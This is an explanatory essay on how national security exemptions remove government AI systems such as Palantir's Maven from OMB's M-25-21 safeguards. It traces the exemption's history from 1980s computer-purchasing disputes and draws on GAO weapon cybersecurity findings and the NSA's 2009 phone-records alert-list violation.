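# National security exemptions and the oversight of government AI

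## Which government AI is exempt, and from what?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, sets the rules for most of the artificial intelligence (AI) that United States government agencies use. Since April 2025 these rules have been in a memorandum numbered M-25-21, which excludes national security systems. These are, roughly, the computer systems that the government uses for intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, military command, weapons and classified work. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies run them under separate rules, with their own reviewers. A clause that leaves such systems out of rules binding the rest of the government is a national security exemption.

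A benefits agency might use AI to sort claims into those to pay right away and those to hold as possible fraud. Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, has a similar project, the WISeR model, to test whether AI can speed up prior authorization, the approval a patient needs before certain treatments. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, warns that a wrong flag could delay or deny care the patient needs. An agency that relies on such a tool has to test it first, assess its likely effects, keep people responsible for it and give claimants a way to appeal.

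Palantir's Maven Smart System helps the US military choose targets. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that users identify a target, work with the software to find the best weapon or unit to attack it, pick one of the proposed courses of action and carry it out, "all from one system" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Every combatant command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). None of the M-25-21 requirements that apply to the claims tool apply to Maven.

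### What the ordinary rules require

Most of the requirements in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) concern high-impact AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects on someone's rights or privacy, on access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services, on health and safety, or on critical infrastructure and strategic assets. OMB also lists fifteen purposes for which it presumes that AI is high-impact, including deciding who gets benefits and detecting fraud against government programs. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

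An agency must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before deployment, it tests the tool against the results it expects in the real world and writes an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, cost, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the tool is running, the agency monitors it for failures and harm, trains its operators, and keeps human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable. It offers the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and takes feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

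Agencies must also list their AI uses every year, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report, among other things, whether they tested each high-impact tool in full operation before deploying it, whether anyone reviewed it independently and whether people can contest its results. Agencies may withhold information that the law protects from disclosure, but not to hide a violation or avoid embarrassment. The 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

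These rules leave agencies a good deal of discretion. The chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices after finding in writing that it would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots do not have to follow the practices if the same officer certifies them. Much also depends on how agencies interpret "principal basis". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported August 2026 advice from the government's personnel office that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably does not reach the threshold. Langevin notes that OMB's previous memorandum, from the Biden administration, required agencies to notify the public in plain language and to let people opt out of some AI decisions, and that M-25-21 has neither requirement. OMB also says the memorandum gives members of the public no rights.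 The exemption therefore removes checks that agencies mostly run on themselves, along with a public record of whether they ran them. The record is probably the bigger loss, because it is the part outsiders can use.

OMB's memorandum does not cover "AI when it is being used as a component of ...". The exemption depends on how a model is used, so an agency can run one commercial model in two places and owe OMB's safeguards in only one of them. In a footnote, OMB explains that other policies govern these systems and refers agencies to the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, the intelligence community's ethics principles and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. OMB repeated the point in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025). A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, now takes precedence over those documents. It replaced President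 Biden's NSM-25 in June 2026 and, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), presses agencies to move faster.

### What counts as a national security system

OMB took its definition of a national security system from a statute on information security, section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the U.S. Code. The definition covers any information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor runs on its behalf, if at least one of six grounds applies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for civilian agencies, published a guide to these grounds soon after Congress first enacted the definition in 2002. *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003) interprets them as follows.

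- The system's function, operation or use involves intelligence activities. Barker takes this to mean everything that the intelligence agencies may do under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that sets out their powers.
- It involves cryptologic activities related to national security. These include signals intelligence, the interception and analysis of communications and other electronic signals, as well as the protection of the government's own sensitive communications.
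- It involves command and control of military forces, which Barker describes as a commander's planning, directing and coordinating of forces on a mission.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system. Barker counts only weapons that US military forces own or control, along with any weapon of mass destruction.
- It is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions.
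- Procedures for classified information protect it at all times. In Barker's checklist, any system that stores, processes or communicates classified information qualifies.

Congress added one exclusion, for systems meant for routine administrative and business work such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. It applies only to the fifth ground, which covers critical missions, so a payroll system that holds classified data is still a national security system. Barker narrows the exclusion further, to systems that agencies use exclusively for routine business. On this reading, a logistics system that deployed troops urgently depend on is not routine.

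### Who decides

Each agency decides which of its systems count as national security systems, and nobody outside the executive branch has a part in the process. Under Barker's guide, the agency head designates an information security official, who applies the six questions or an equivalent method. One "yes" is enough to qualify a system. The manager of a military or intelligence mission can also add a system by determining that the mission depends on it. If the system's owner disagrees, either side can take the dispute to OMB and to the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the interagency body that sets security policy for these systems.

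Agencies have used this discretion differently. In guidance that was online by 2009, the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that oversees the classification system, wrote that the CIA's director had designated every CIA system a national security system. The office also wrote that not all Pentagon systems qualify, and that it knew of no comprehensive list.

In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* ordered every agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it yearly. It also directed the CNSS to set up a working group to "deconflict" which systems in civilian agencies count as national security systems, which suggests that agencies had been applying the definition inconsistently. For cybersecurity purposes, NSPM-12 extends the term to two more groups of systems that the U.S. Code lists separately,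 so an agency's inventory may be longer than the list of systems that M-25-21 leaves out.

### Five cases

Maven is the easiest case. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a March 2026 memo, obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), that making it a permanent program would give commanders the command and control they need. The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters story, describes it as a command-and-control platform that analyses battlefield data and identifies targets. That meets the third ground, and the Information Security Oversight Office noted that command systems can qualify even when they handle only unclassified data. Without the exemption, Maven would very likely count as high-impact, because OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes AI used for attacks that could seriously injure people. That entry can still apply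 to systems that are not exempt. On Barker's reading of "weapon", for example, an armed robot belonging to a civilian police agency would not meet the fourth ground, so M-25-21 would cover it unless another ground applied.

A tool that sifts intercepted communications for an agency like the National Security Agency (NSA) meets the first two grounds. It is also exempt because OMB does not impose the seven practices on the intelligence community (IC), the group of intelligence agencies and offices that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates. The rules are harder to apply when such a tool moves to another office, because some agencies, such as the FBI, have an intelligence element that belongs to the IC and a much larger part that does not. If the FBI's criminal investigators adopted the same software for unclassified evidence, OMB's rules on AI in law enforcement would seem to apply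 to them and not to their colleagues in the intelligence branch.

The sixth ground covers any chatbot on a classified network, even one that staff only use to tidy up emails, because the network handles classified information. The US military has made deals with seven technology companies to use their AI on classified systems, according to SecurityWeek. The exemption makes little difference for most office uses, since drafting and summarizing would seldom count as high-impact on an unclassified network either. It matters more if an official uses the chatbot to help decide, for example, who keeps a security clearance. On an unclassified system, that use could trigger requirements for testing, an impact assessment and an appeal.

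M-25-21 covers a payroll assistant at the Pentagon if it runs on an ordinary unclassified system, because Congress excluded payroll and other routine uses from the fifth ground and no other ground applies. OMB presumes that AI which determines pay is high-impact, so an assistant that decides what someone receives would need the full set of practices, while one that only explains a payslip probably would not. Coverage is doubtful for an intelligence agency's payroll, because the Information Security Oversight Office says that routine applications do qualify as national security systems if they pertain to intelligence, cryptology, military forces or weapons. Taken literally, "pertaining to military forces" could include most of the Pentagon's administrative systems, though the same office also wrote that some Pentagon systems are not national security systems because of the exclusion.

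Facial recognition at the border is the least settled of the five. US Customs and Border Protection, which checks travelers, is a law enforcement agency outside the IC. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when police agencies use it for biometric identification, when it picks one face out of many in publicly accessible spaces, and when it assesses the risk posed by foreigners seeking entry. Both facts suggest that the ordinary rules apply. But if the tool compares faces with a watchlist that draws on classified intelligence, the agency's engineering decisions can determine which rules protect the traveler. M-25-21 applies if the agency loads an unclassified extract of the list into the tool. If the matching happens inside a classified system, the sixth ground exempts it, although the traveler has the same experience and the same reason to want an appeal.

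### What the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies still owe

Besides exempting national security systems, M-25-21 contains narrower exceptions for particular agencies, which apply even to AI unrelated to a national security system. The table shows how these exceptions apply.

| Duty for AI outside national security systems | Civilian agencies | Pentagon | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
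| Name a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apply the seven practices to high-impact AI | Yes | Yes | Encouraged only |
| Report waivers to OMB and publish summaries of them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish an AI strategy | Large agencies only | No | No |
| Publish a yearly inventory of AI uses | Yes | No | No |

The Pentagon has to test and assess its high-impact payroll or hiring AI like any other department, and it has to publish a summary whenever it waives one of the required practices. But it does not have to publish a list of the AI it uses. The public can therefore learn that the Pentagon excused a tool from a safeguard, but not how many tools it did not excuse or which ones it never treated as high-impact. The Information Security Oversight Office regards all intelligence systems as national security systems, so M-25-21 covers hardly any of the intelligence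 agencies' AI.

### Who can still look

An exemption from OMB's rules does not exempt a system from audit. Congress made this explicit for computer security. Section 3555 of title 44 of the U.S. Code (2023) requires an independent evaluation of every agency's information security each year, including its national security systems. Under the same section, only an entity designated by the agency head may evaluate those systems, and it must protect what it learns about their weaknesses. Section 3557 makes the agency head responsible for keeping the same systems secure, so the official who would be accountable for a bad result chooses the evaluator.

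For an agency's other systems, the inspector general (IG) does the yearly evaluation or picks an outside auditor. An IG is an independent auditor and investigator inside an agency who reports to both its head and Congress. The IGs of the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA can examine classified programs, although agency heads can restrict some of their work on national security grounds. IGs also check whether agencies follow the ordinary AI rules. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's IG found that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of its high-impact uses (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026).

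The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress and can compare agencies with one another. Before OMB had issued any guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, GAO reviewed how 23 agencies were handling the AI requirements that already applied to them. Ten had met all of their requirements, twelve had met some and one was exempt. Such a count requires a common requirement to measure against. When GAO or an IG examines exempt AI, it has to judge it against the agency's own policies, the separate regime or general standards of good management, so what it can find depends partly on how demanding those are.

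The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests in which ordinary troops use major weapons under conditions close to combat, and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. The office concentrates on large programs, so it may never review a small software tool.

Congressional committees hold the widest powers. The armed services and intelligence committees can question officials in closed sessions, demand documents and attach conditions to funding, and they write the laws that the separate regime has to follow. Feinberg's decision to make Maven a program of record, with its own stable funding, should make the program easier for the committees to follow in the budget.

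The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has the narrowest mandate. It is a small independent agency that reviews the government's counterterrorism programs for their effects on privacy and civil liberties, and it can see classified material. It could review a border watchlist or AI that searches intercepted messages for terrorist plots, but not a targeting system for a conventional war.

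## Where did the exemption come from, and what is the case for it?

In 1980 and 1981, during a dispute over who could buy computers for the military, Congress wrote five of the six grounds for counting something as a national security system. Congress and successive presidents have hardly changed the wording since, but they have used it in a growing set of rules on purchasing, computer security, the management of information technology and, since 2020, AI.

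### A quarrel about buying computers

In the 1960s the federal government was the world's largest buyer of computers and managed them badly. Timothy Traaen, a Navy supply officer, writes in *The Brooks Acts* (1995) that 500,000 hours of computer time went unused because work from overloaded machines would not run on idle ones. Congress responded with the Brooks Act of 1965, named after Representative Jack Brooks of Texas. It gave the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, sole authority to buy general-purpose computers for every department. GSA could delegate that authority, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) kept control of policy.

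According to Traaen, by 1980 four members of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs had argued that the Act significantly delayed defense and intelligence purchases, and that expanding GSA's role could seriously undermine national defense. In the *Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980*, Congress gave OMB more responsibility for how agencies bought and used computers, but left out five kinds of system. These were the first five grounds of today's definition, with the same exclusion for payroll and other routine uses.

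The 1980 act did not affect GSA's authority. Congress limited that authority a year later in the Warner Amendment, named after Senator John Warner of Virginia. Under section 2315 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon no longer needed GSA's permission to buy computers for the same five purposes. The 1981 list dropped the word "direct" from the 1980 list's "direct command and control" of forces, so it covered command and control of any kind.

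Supporters of the amendment relied heavily on the failure of an air defense warning system. GAO told Congress in *Increased Emphasis on Improving Procurement Practices* (1981) that poor planning and management, not the Brooks Act, had caused the system's problems, and that legislation would be premature.

In *Agreement Needed on DOD Guidelines for Exempting Certain ADP Equipment* (1982), GAO then compared the criteria that different parts of the Pentagon had proposed for using the exemption and found some confusion. The Army and the Navy wanted to exempt systems closely tied to mobilization, deployment and combat readiness. The Defense Logistics Agency wanted to exempt whatever was necessary to employ or sustain forces, although Congress had named logistics as a routine use. The NSA, which had some of the most sensitive computers in the government, planned to keep buying under the existing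 procedures.

The Pentagon issued interim guidelines on the exemption in February 1982. GAO thought the guidelines mostly followed the law, and noted that they barred officials from adding a small exempt application to an ordinary system to exempt the whole system. But they also exempted anything that was part of the worldwide military command and control system, including an upgrade for booking passengers on military flights. GAO found the guidance on mapping, airlift, ports and communications "very broad and, perhaps, subject to abuse". Two senior Pentagon officials would settle doubtful cases. GAO recommended that the Pentagon agree on the boundary with OMB and GSA, and that OMB monitor it. GAO lists both recommendations as implemented.

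The exemption's boundary was in dispute again within four years. The Air Force was buying computers for a logistics database without going through GSA, and GAO concluded in *Computer Buys* (1986) that the database had no part in mission-critical or wartime decisions. GAO asked the Pentagon to define the exempt categories more precisely and to send the purchase to GSA. The Pentagon disagreed, and GAO closed both recommendations as not implemented. Because GAO can only make recommendations, the Pentagon's interpretation of its own exemption stood.

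Later that year GAO tested the main argument for the amendment, that it would speed up purchases. *ADP Procurement* (1986) counted 141 purchases under the exemption since 1981 and compared them with purchases under the Brooks Act. It found no significant difference in the share that were competitive, the procedures that officials followed or the total time they took. The Pentagon no longer needed outside approval for these purchases, but its own process was apparently still slow.

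### From purchasing to security

In 1984 President Reagan extended military authority into civilian computing. National Security Decision Directive 145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), set security policy for systems holding classified information and for those holding "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. It named the NSA's director as national manager, with authority to examine agencies' systems and approve security standards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Computer Security Act of 1987* describes the objection in Congress that a military intelligence agency should not control unclassified information.

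Congress returned security for civilian computers to a civilian agency in the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which became law in January 1988. The Act had the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, write security standards for ordinary federal computers, and limited the NSA to technical advice. It excluded the systems on the 1980 and 1981 lists, along with a sixth category, systems protected at all times by procedures for classified information. The exemption now applied to security standards as well as purchasing rules. Its original purpose was to keep civilian buyers out of military computing, and it now also served to keep the NSA out of civilian computing.

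Agencies soon applied the new exclusion to themselves. In August 1988, after GAO had begun checking whether agencies complied with the act, the CIA's security director wrote in the agency's *Computer Security Act of 1987, Public Law 100-235, 8 January 1988* (1988) that it had already told OMB it was exempt and should tell GAO the same. One of his reasons was that the CIA protected all its sensitive systems to the standards for classified information, so its claim to exemption rested partly on its own choice of how to protect its computers.

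In July 1990, President George H. W. Bush replaced Reagan's directive with National Security Directive 42, the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990). The new directive gave the exempt systems their present name, national security systems, and created an interagency committee to write their security rules. The defense secretary was in overall charge, the NSA's director remained national manager, and the committee had no authority over other systems. The committee became the CNSS in 2001.

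The *Information Technology Management Reform Act of 1996*, usually called the Clinger-Cohen Act, repealed GSA's authority and with it the purchasing rule behind the original exemption. Congress kept the five-part list and used it to exempt national security systems throughout the government from many of the act's new rules on managing information technology. Agencies still had to measure how well these systems performed and make a chief information officer responsible for them. They also had to weigh the costs, benefits and risks of new investments "to the extent practicable". Most of this still applies under section 11103 of title 40 of the U.S. Code (2023), although in 2016 Congress relaxed the investment rules for computers built into weapons.

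The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 combined the five purposes and the classified category into the definition that OMB uses today. It also withheld most of OMB's security powers from systems that meet the definition, according to the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director*. In 2006 Congress rewrote the Warner clause around the same definition, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2020). The security act's 2014 successor gave the Department of Homeland Security a larger role in protecting civilian agencies' systems, but not national security systems. By then the list of purposes, originally written to settle who could buy a mainframe, had become the general boundary of civilian authority over government computing.

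### The clause enters AI policy

President Trump's Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, set principles for civilian uses of AI. It excluded AI used, in whole or in part, in defense or national security systems, and agencies could identify those systems by the statutory definition or by their own determination. This was the loosest of the AI exclusions, because an agency could exempt a system that met none of the six grounds in the statutory definition.

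Congress exempted institutions rather than systems in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, which required agencies to list their uses of AI. Nothing in the act applies to any part of the intelligence community, whatever the system does. President Biden's OMB went back to exempting systems in memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024. It excluded AI only while an agency was using it as a component of a national security system, and it no longer let agencies determine for themselves which systems qualified. M-25-21 has the same exclusion.

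Suppose the Energy Department used a language model to sort unclassified maintenance records at a nuclear weapons plant. Under the 2020 order, the department could have declared the system exempt. The 2022 exception would not have applied unless the department's intelligence office ran the model, and M-24-10 would have exempted the system only if it met one of the six grounds. The wording has therefore become tighter for civilian agencies, but the change has made little difference to the intelligence agencies, whose systems nearly all qualify anyway.

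### NSPM-12 and the uneven protection of exempt systems

On 12 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum by President Biden on the same subject, and replaced them with NSPM-12, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Defends America's Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026), the White House said the new policy would help give civilian agencies' national security systems a defense "commensurate" with those of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The trade publication HSToday, in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026), called the weaker protection of civilian agencies' systems a recognized gap. The 2002 act probably contributed to this gap by exempting national security systems from most of OMB's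 security powers while leaving many of them with agencies that lacked the Pentagon's resources and expertise.

NSPM-12 rebuilds the CNSS and cuts its voting members to four, from 21 in the 1990 committee, which included the Treasury and the Marine Corps. The four represent the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and the NSA, under a chair from the National Security Council staff. The committee can issue binding directives to any agency that runs a national security system. In 1987 Congress exempted these systems from NIST's security standards, but those standards are now the minimum for them unless the CNSS decides otherwise. OMB oversees compliance by civilian agencies outside the intelligence community and can borrow NSA staff to do so.

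These changes reduce the exemption considerably, but only for cybersecurity. An agency that meets every NIST standard may have protected a model from hackers without checking whether it is accurate. President Trump also ordered that none of these measures impede the work of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, which leaves them room to resist.

### The case for exemption

Secrecy is the most common argument for the exemption. In a 1984 directive, Reagan warned that pieces of unclassified information, taken together, "often can reveal" highly classified information. The same could be true of AI inventories, since an adversary might learn what an agency is looking for from a list of individually harmless tools. This is a strong argument against publishing such a list, but a weaker one against testing the tools or independently reviewing them, because both can be done in secret, as the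 yearly security evaluations of these systems already are.

The senators who opposed the Brooks Act in 1980 argued mainly that it slowed purchasing. Traaen cites GSA figures showing that reviews of purchase requests took an average of 18.4 days, and six to eight weeks for complex ones. GAO's count of 141 purchases is the best reply, though it covers only five years of buying computers and doesn't measure how much an impact assessment would hinder a unit in combat. Traaen answered GAO that the Brooks Act had produced a mass of other regulations, so only repeal could simplify the process. For AI, M-25-21 already allows waivers for critical operations.

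The constitutional argument for exemption rests on the president's command of the armed forces. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a security clearance, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the Supreme Court that the president's power to control access to national security information comes from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress. An advocate of exemption could extend this to the tools that commanders use. But Congress has regulated national security systems since at least 1996, and the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. The argument also does not justify exempting the Pentagon from OMB's memorandum M-25-21, because the president can order the Pentagon, like other agencies, to follow it.

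Supporters of the Warner Amendment also argued that the services understood military equipment and that GSA and OMB did not. This seems to me the best of the four arguments. A civilian reviewer may well not know what error rate is tolerable in a system that identifies submarines. According to Traaen, GSA replied that a reviewer who sees every agency notices things that a single agency misses, and that the defense secretary's office did not supervise its own components well enough. NSPM-12 offers a compromise by lending NSA experts to OMB, so that the outside reviewer has the knowledge it needs.

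### The case against it

Critics say the exemption is too broad, as GAO did in 1982 about airlift and mapping. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union have argued that wide national security exceptions undermine AI rules. The definition depends on a system's purpose, not its secrecy or potential for harm, so it can exempt an unclassified tool that affects many people. Defenders can reply that war makes ordinary systems critical, as the Defense Logistics Agency claimed about supplies, and that a narrow list of exempt systems would fail when the military most needed it.

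The complaint that agencies decide for themselves which systems are exempt has better evidence behind it. The Air Force kept its logistics database outside GSA's control although GAO and Brooks's committee both objected, and the CIA decided that the whole 1987 act did not apply to it. Agencies can reply that outsiders can't judge whether a mission depends on a system without knowing the mission. NSPM-12 partly addresses the complaint, because the NSA will now see how many systems each agency treats as exempt and how many it doesn't. But the working group on doubtful cases covers only civilian agencies, not the Pentagon, whose classifications GAO disputed in the 1980s.

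Exemption also deprives the public of evidence. In September 1990 Marc Rotenberg of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group, asked for a copy of the new directive on national security systems. The National Security Council took until April 1992 to release part of it, and withheld even its format as classified. Defenders reply that Congress and the inspectors general can read the withheld material. In 1986 GAO could test the claim about speed because it could compare exempt purchases with ordinary ones. An outsider trying to make the same comparison for AI today would have no list of the Pentagon's uses to start from.

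## What happened to oversight of earlier exempt systems?

Outsiders can rarely check how an exempt system fares under its separate rules, because the agencies keep most of the evidence secret. In two cases, enough of it came out to follow what happened. Since the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress had left the computers inside US weapons out of the civilian security standards. The Pentagon could set its own rules for these computers, and for many years it did not apply its cybersecurity policies to them at all. In the other case, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under strict conditions set by a court, and it broke those conditions every day for more than two and a half years without the court knowing.

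### Weapons that two people could take over

A modern weapon may depend on software to target a missile, fly an aircraft or supply a pilot with oxygen, and an enemy who got into that software could stop the weapon working. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to examine how well the Pentagon protected the weapons it was developing, and *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) was GAO's first report in response. GAO relied on reports of tests that the Pentagon's testers had run on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, including at least one program from each service. In these tests a team plays the attacker, and the testers record whether the weapon's operators can keep the team out, notice it, respond to it and recover. GAO also interviewed the testers, the NSA and the offices in charge of nine major programs.

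Nearly every major program that the Pentagon tested in those years had a weakness serious enough to endanger its mission. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team could watch the operators' screens and interfere with what they saw. A third made a message appear on the operators' terminals telling them to insert two quarters to continue. The teams seldom needed much skill. Several weapons used commercial software with the default password still in place, so the testers looked the password up on the internet. In one test, the testers had to stop because a simple scan of the system raised safety concerns.

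Operators often did not notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went undiscovered even though it was deliberately "noisy". When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. On another weapon, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the team, but the operators had stopped paying attention to the alarm because it was always red.

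These examples come from different tests, and GAO withheld the names of the weapons, so they do not describe a typical program. A program office can also repair a weakness before the weapon reaches the troops. But the tests probably understated the danger. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, while a determined adversary could spend months or years. One team had only 41 hours. Another could not attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon relied on it. GAO concluded that the Pentagon likely knew about only a small part of the weaknesses.

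### How the program offices responded

Many program officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Staff at one defense agency could not produce test results to support their confidence and instead listed the security controls they had installed. Testers routinely got past such controls. For example, one weapon limited what each user could do, but its internal communications were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

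Officials who did have test results sometimes called the tests unrealistic, because the testers had received more access and design information than an enemy would have. Testers and NSA officials replied that this help made up for limits on time and money that a serious adversary would not face. The testers' argument seems stronger, since most teams needed little of the help. Bad results also did not reliably lead to repairs. On one weapon, the program office had fixed only one of twenty weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the next team used the same weaknesses to take control. Officials said they had identified a solution and blamed contractor error for the failure to put it in place.

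In 1991 the National Research Council warned that society was becoming more vulnerable to attacks on computers built into physical processes. GAO reported in 1996 that attackers had seized control of entire defense systems, many of which supported critical functions such as weapons. Despite these warnings, the Pentagon concentrated in those years on its networks and on ordinary systems such as accounting. Its main requirements policy did not tell programs to plan for surviving a cyberattack. Before about 2014, program offices used this as a reason to avoid cybersecurity assessments, arguing that without a requirement the testers had nothing to evaluate. Test officials told GAO that many people in the department did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapons.

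Around 2014 the Pentagon began to take the problem seriously. It explicitly extended its cybersecurity policies to weapons and required operational testers to treat cyberattack as rigorously as any other threat. By 2018 it had issued or revised at least 15 policies and guides. A 2015 law also required it to evaluate the weaknesses of every weapon system by the end of 2019. In 2018 GAO thought it was too early to tell whether any of this was working, because a weapon designed under the new requirements would take many years to reach operational testing. It also warned that the effort could lose momentum. In 2017 GAO had found that the Pentagon's principal cyber adviser had closed the task of assessing weapons, and it recommended that the adviser's criteria for closing a task consider whether the task had been done.

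Supporters of the exemption argue that the military understands its own equipment best, and some of GAO's evidence supports them. A faulty patch that would be a nuisance in an email system could be catastrophic in an aircraft. One program was supposed to install patches within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a patch could take months. The RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the military, had found that the Pentagon designed its security controls for ordinary information technology rather than weapons. Yet the separate framework that the Pentagon eventually extended to weapons resembled the one that had already been in general use across the government for years.

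Secrecy also made the weapons harder to protect. The Pentagon usually classifies weaknesses in fielded weapons as top secret or higher, since an enemy who learned of them could use them. As a result, officials who assessed the weapons could not tell one program about the specific flaws they had found in another, and designers could repeat them. Some of the people defending a system lacked the clearance to learn what threatened it. The argument for secrecy in the previous section was about what the public may know, but classification also kept the Pentagon's own staff from learning from one another's mistakes.

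### The phone records and the alert list

Two declassified documents from early 2009 contain most of what the public knows about the NSA's mistake. One is an order by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009), whose federal judges hear the government's surveillance requests in secret. The other is the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), which includes a sworn declaration by Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director.

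In May 2006 the court first allowed the NSA to collect call records in bulk under section 215 of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. The records included the numbers in contact and the date and time of each call, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of them concerned people whom the FBI was not investigating, and the government could not otherwise have lawfully gathered them on that scale. The court agreed because the government swore that the collection was vital to national security and promised to control tightly how analysts used the records.

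The most important control was that analysts could access the archived records only with a phone number for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups. That standard required specific facts that would lead a sensible person to suspect the link. Activity protected by the First Amendment, such as political speech, could not be the only basis for suspecting an American.

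The NSA had an automated system for drawing its analysts' attention to new calls, which it called the alert list. It worked as follows.

1. The NSA put on the list phone numbers that it was already targeting for counterterrorism under its general intelligence powers, along with US numbers that its analysts considered relevant to terrorism.
2. As new records arrived from the phone companies, a computer compared them with the numbers on the list.
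3. If a listed foreign number had been in contact with a US number, or a listed US number with a foreign one, the system sent an alert to the NSA's counterterrorism staff.
4. If the listed number had already met the court's standard, the system automatically searched the stored archive for its contacts, then for the contacts of those contacts. The court allowed up to three such steps, or "hops".
5. If the number had not met the standard, the system did not search the archive. A supervisor considered whether the facts justified suspicion, and analysts could search with the number only if they did.

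The designers therefore applied the court's standard at the fourth and fifth steps. The violation occurred at the second step, where the computer checked the new records against every number on the list, approved or not. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which the NSA had approved 1,935, or about 11 percent. NSA staff had either not assessed the rest against the standard or decided that they did not qualify.

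### What the NSA told the court

The court knew about the alert list but had a false description of it. In August 2006, in its first report on the program, the NSA described a list of 3,980 numbers and said that every foreign number on it had met the standard. It said the US numbers were either approved by the court or in direct contact with a qualifying foreign number. It gave a similar description in every later report. The totals were also wrong, because the NSA had taken them from a different list, its historical record of which numbers it had assessed. In December 2008 it reported 27,090 numbers, thousands more than the alert list contained a month later.

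Alexander gave several explanations. NSA staff used "archived data" to mean records already stored in the databases that analysts search, so the people who built the system thought the court's standard did not apply to incoming records. An NSA lawyer had approved the written procedures on that understanding the day after the court's first order. Another NSA lawyer, who drafted the August 2006 report, wrongly believed that the list contained only approved numbers. He asked colleagues to make sure everything he had written was "absolutely true", and nobody corrected the error. Alexander added that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

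In a court order, Judge Reggie Walton found that the NSA's interpretation "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to move records into its archive, so under its interpretation it could have avoided the standard by searching the records first, making compliance "merely optional". Walton also doubted that the cause was a misunderstanding of the wording. The NSA had suggested that its lawyers' approval was unsurprising because the alert procedures were similar to those for its other intelligence collection. Walton took this to mean that the agency had been treating Americans' call records like data it collected under other powers, where the court's restrictions did not apply.

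### Who found the error, and why others did not

Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division found the error at a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009, when an agency representative answered their question about how the alert list worked. They emailed the agency the same day to check that they had understood, received confirmation on 14 January and notified the court on 15 January. The program had been running for nearly 32 months. Justice Department staff had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions on the program, and the NSA found no sign that anyone had raised the question at any of them.

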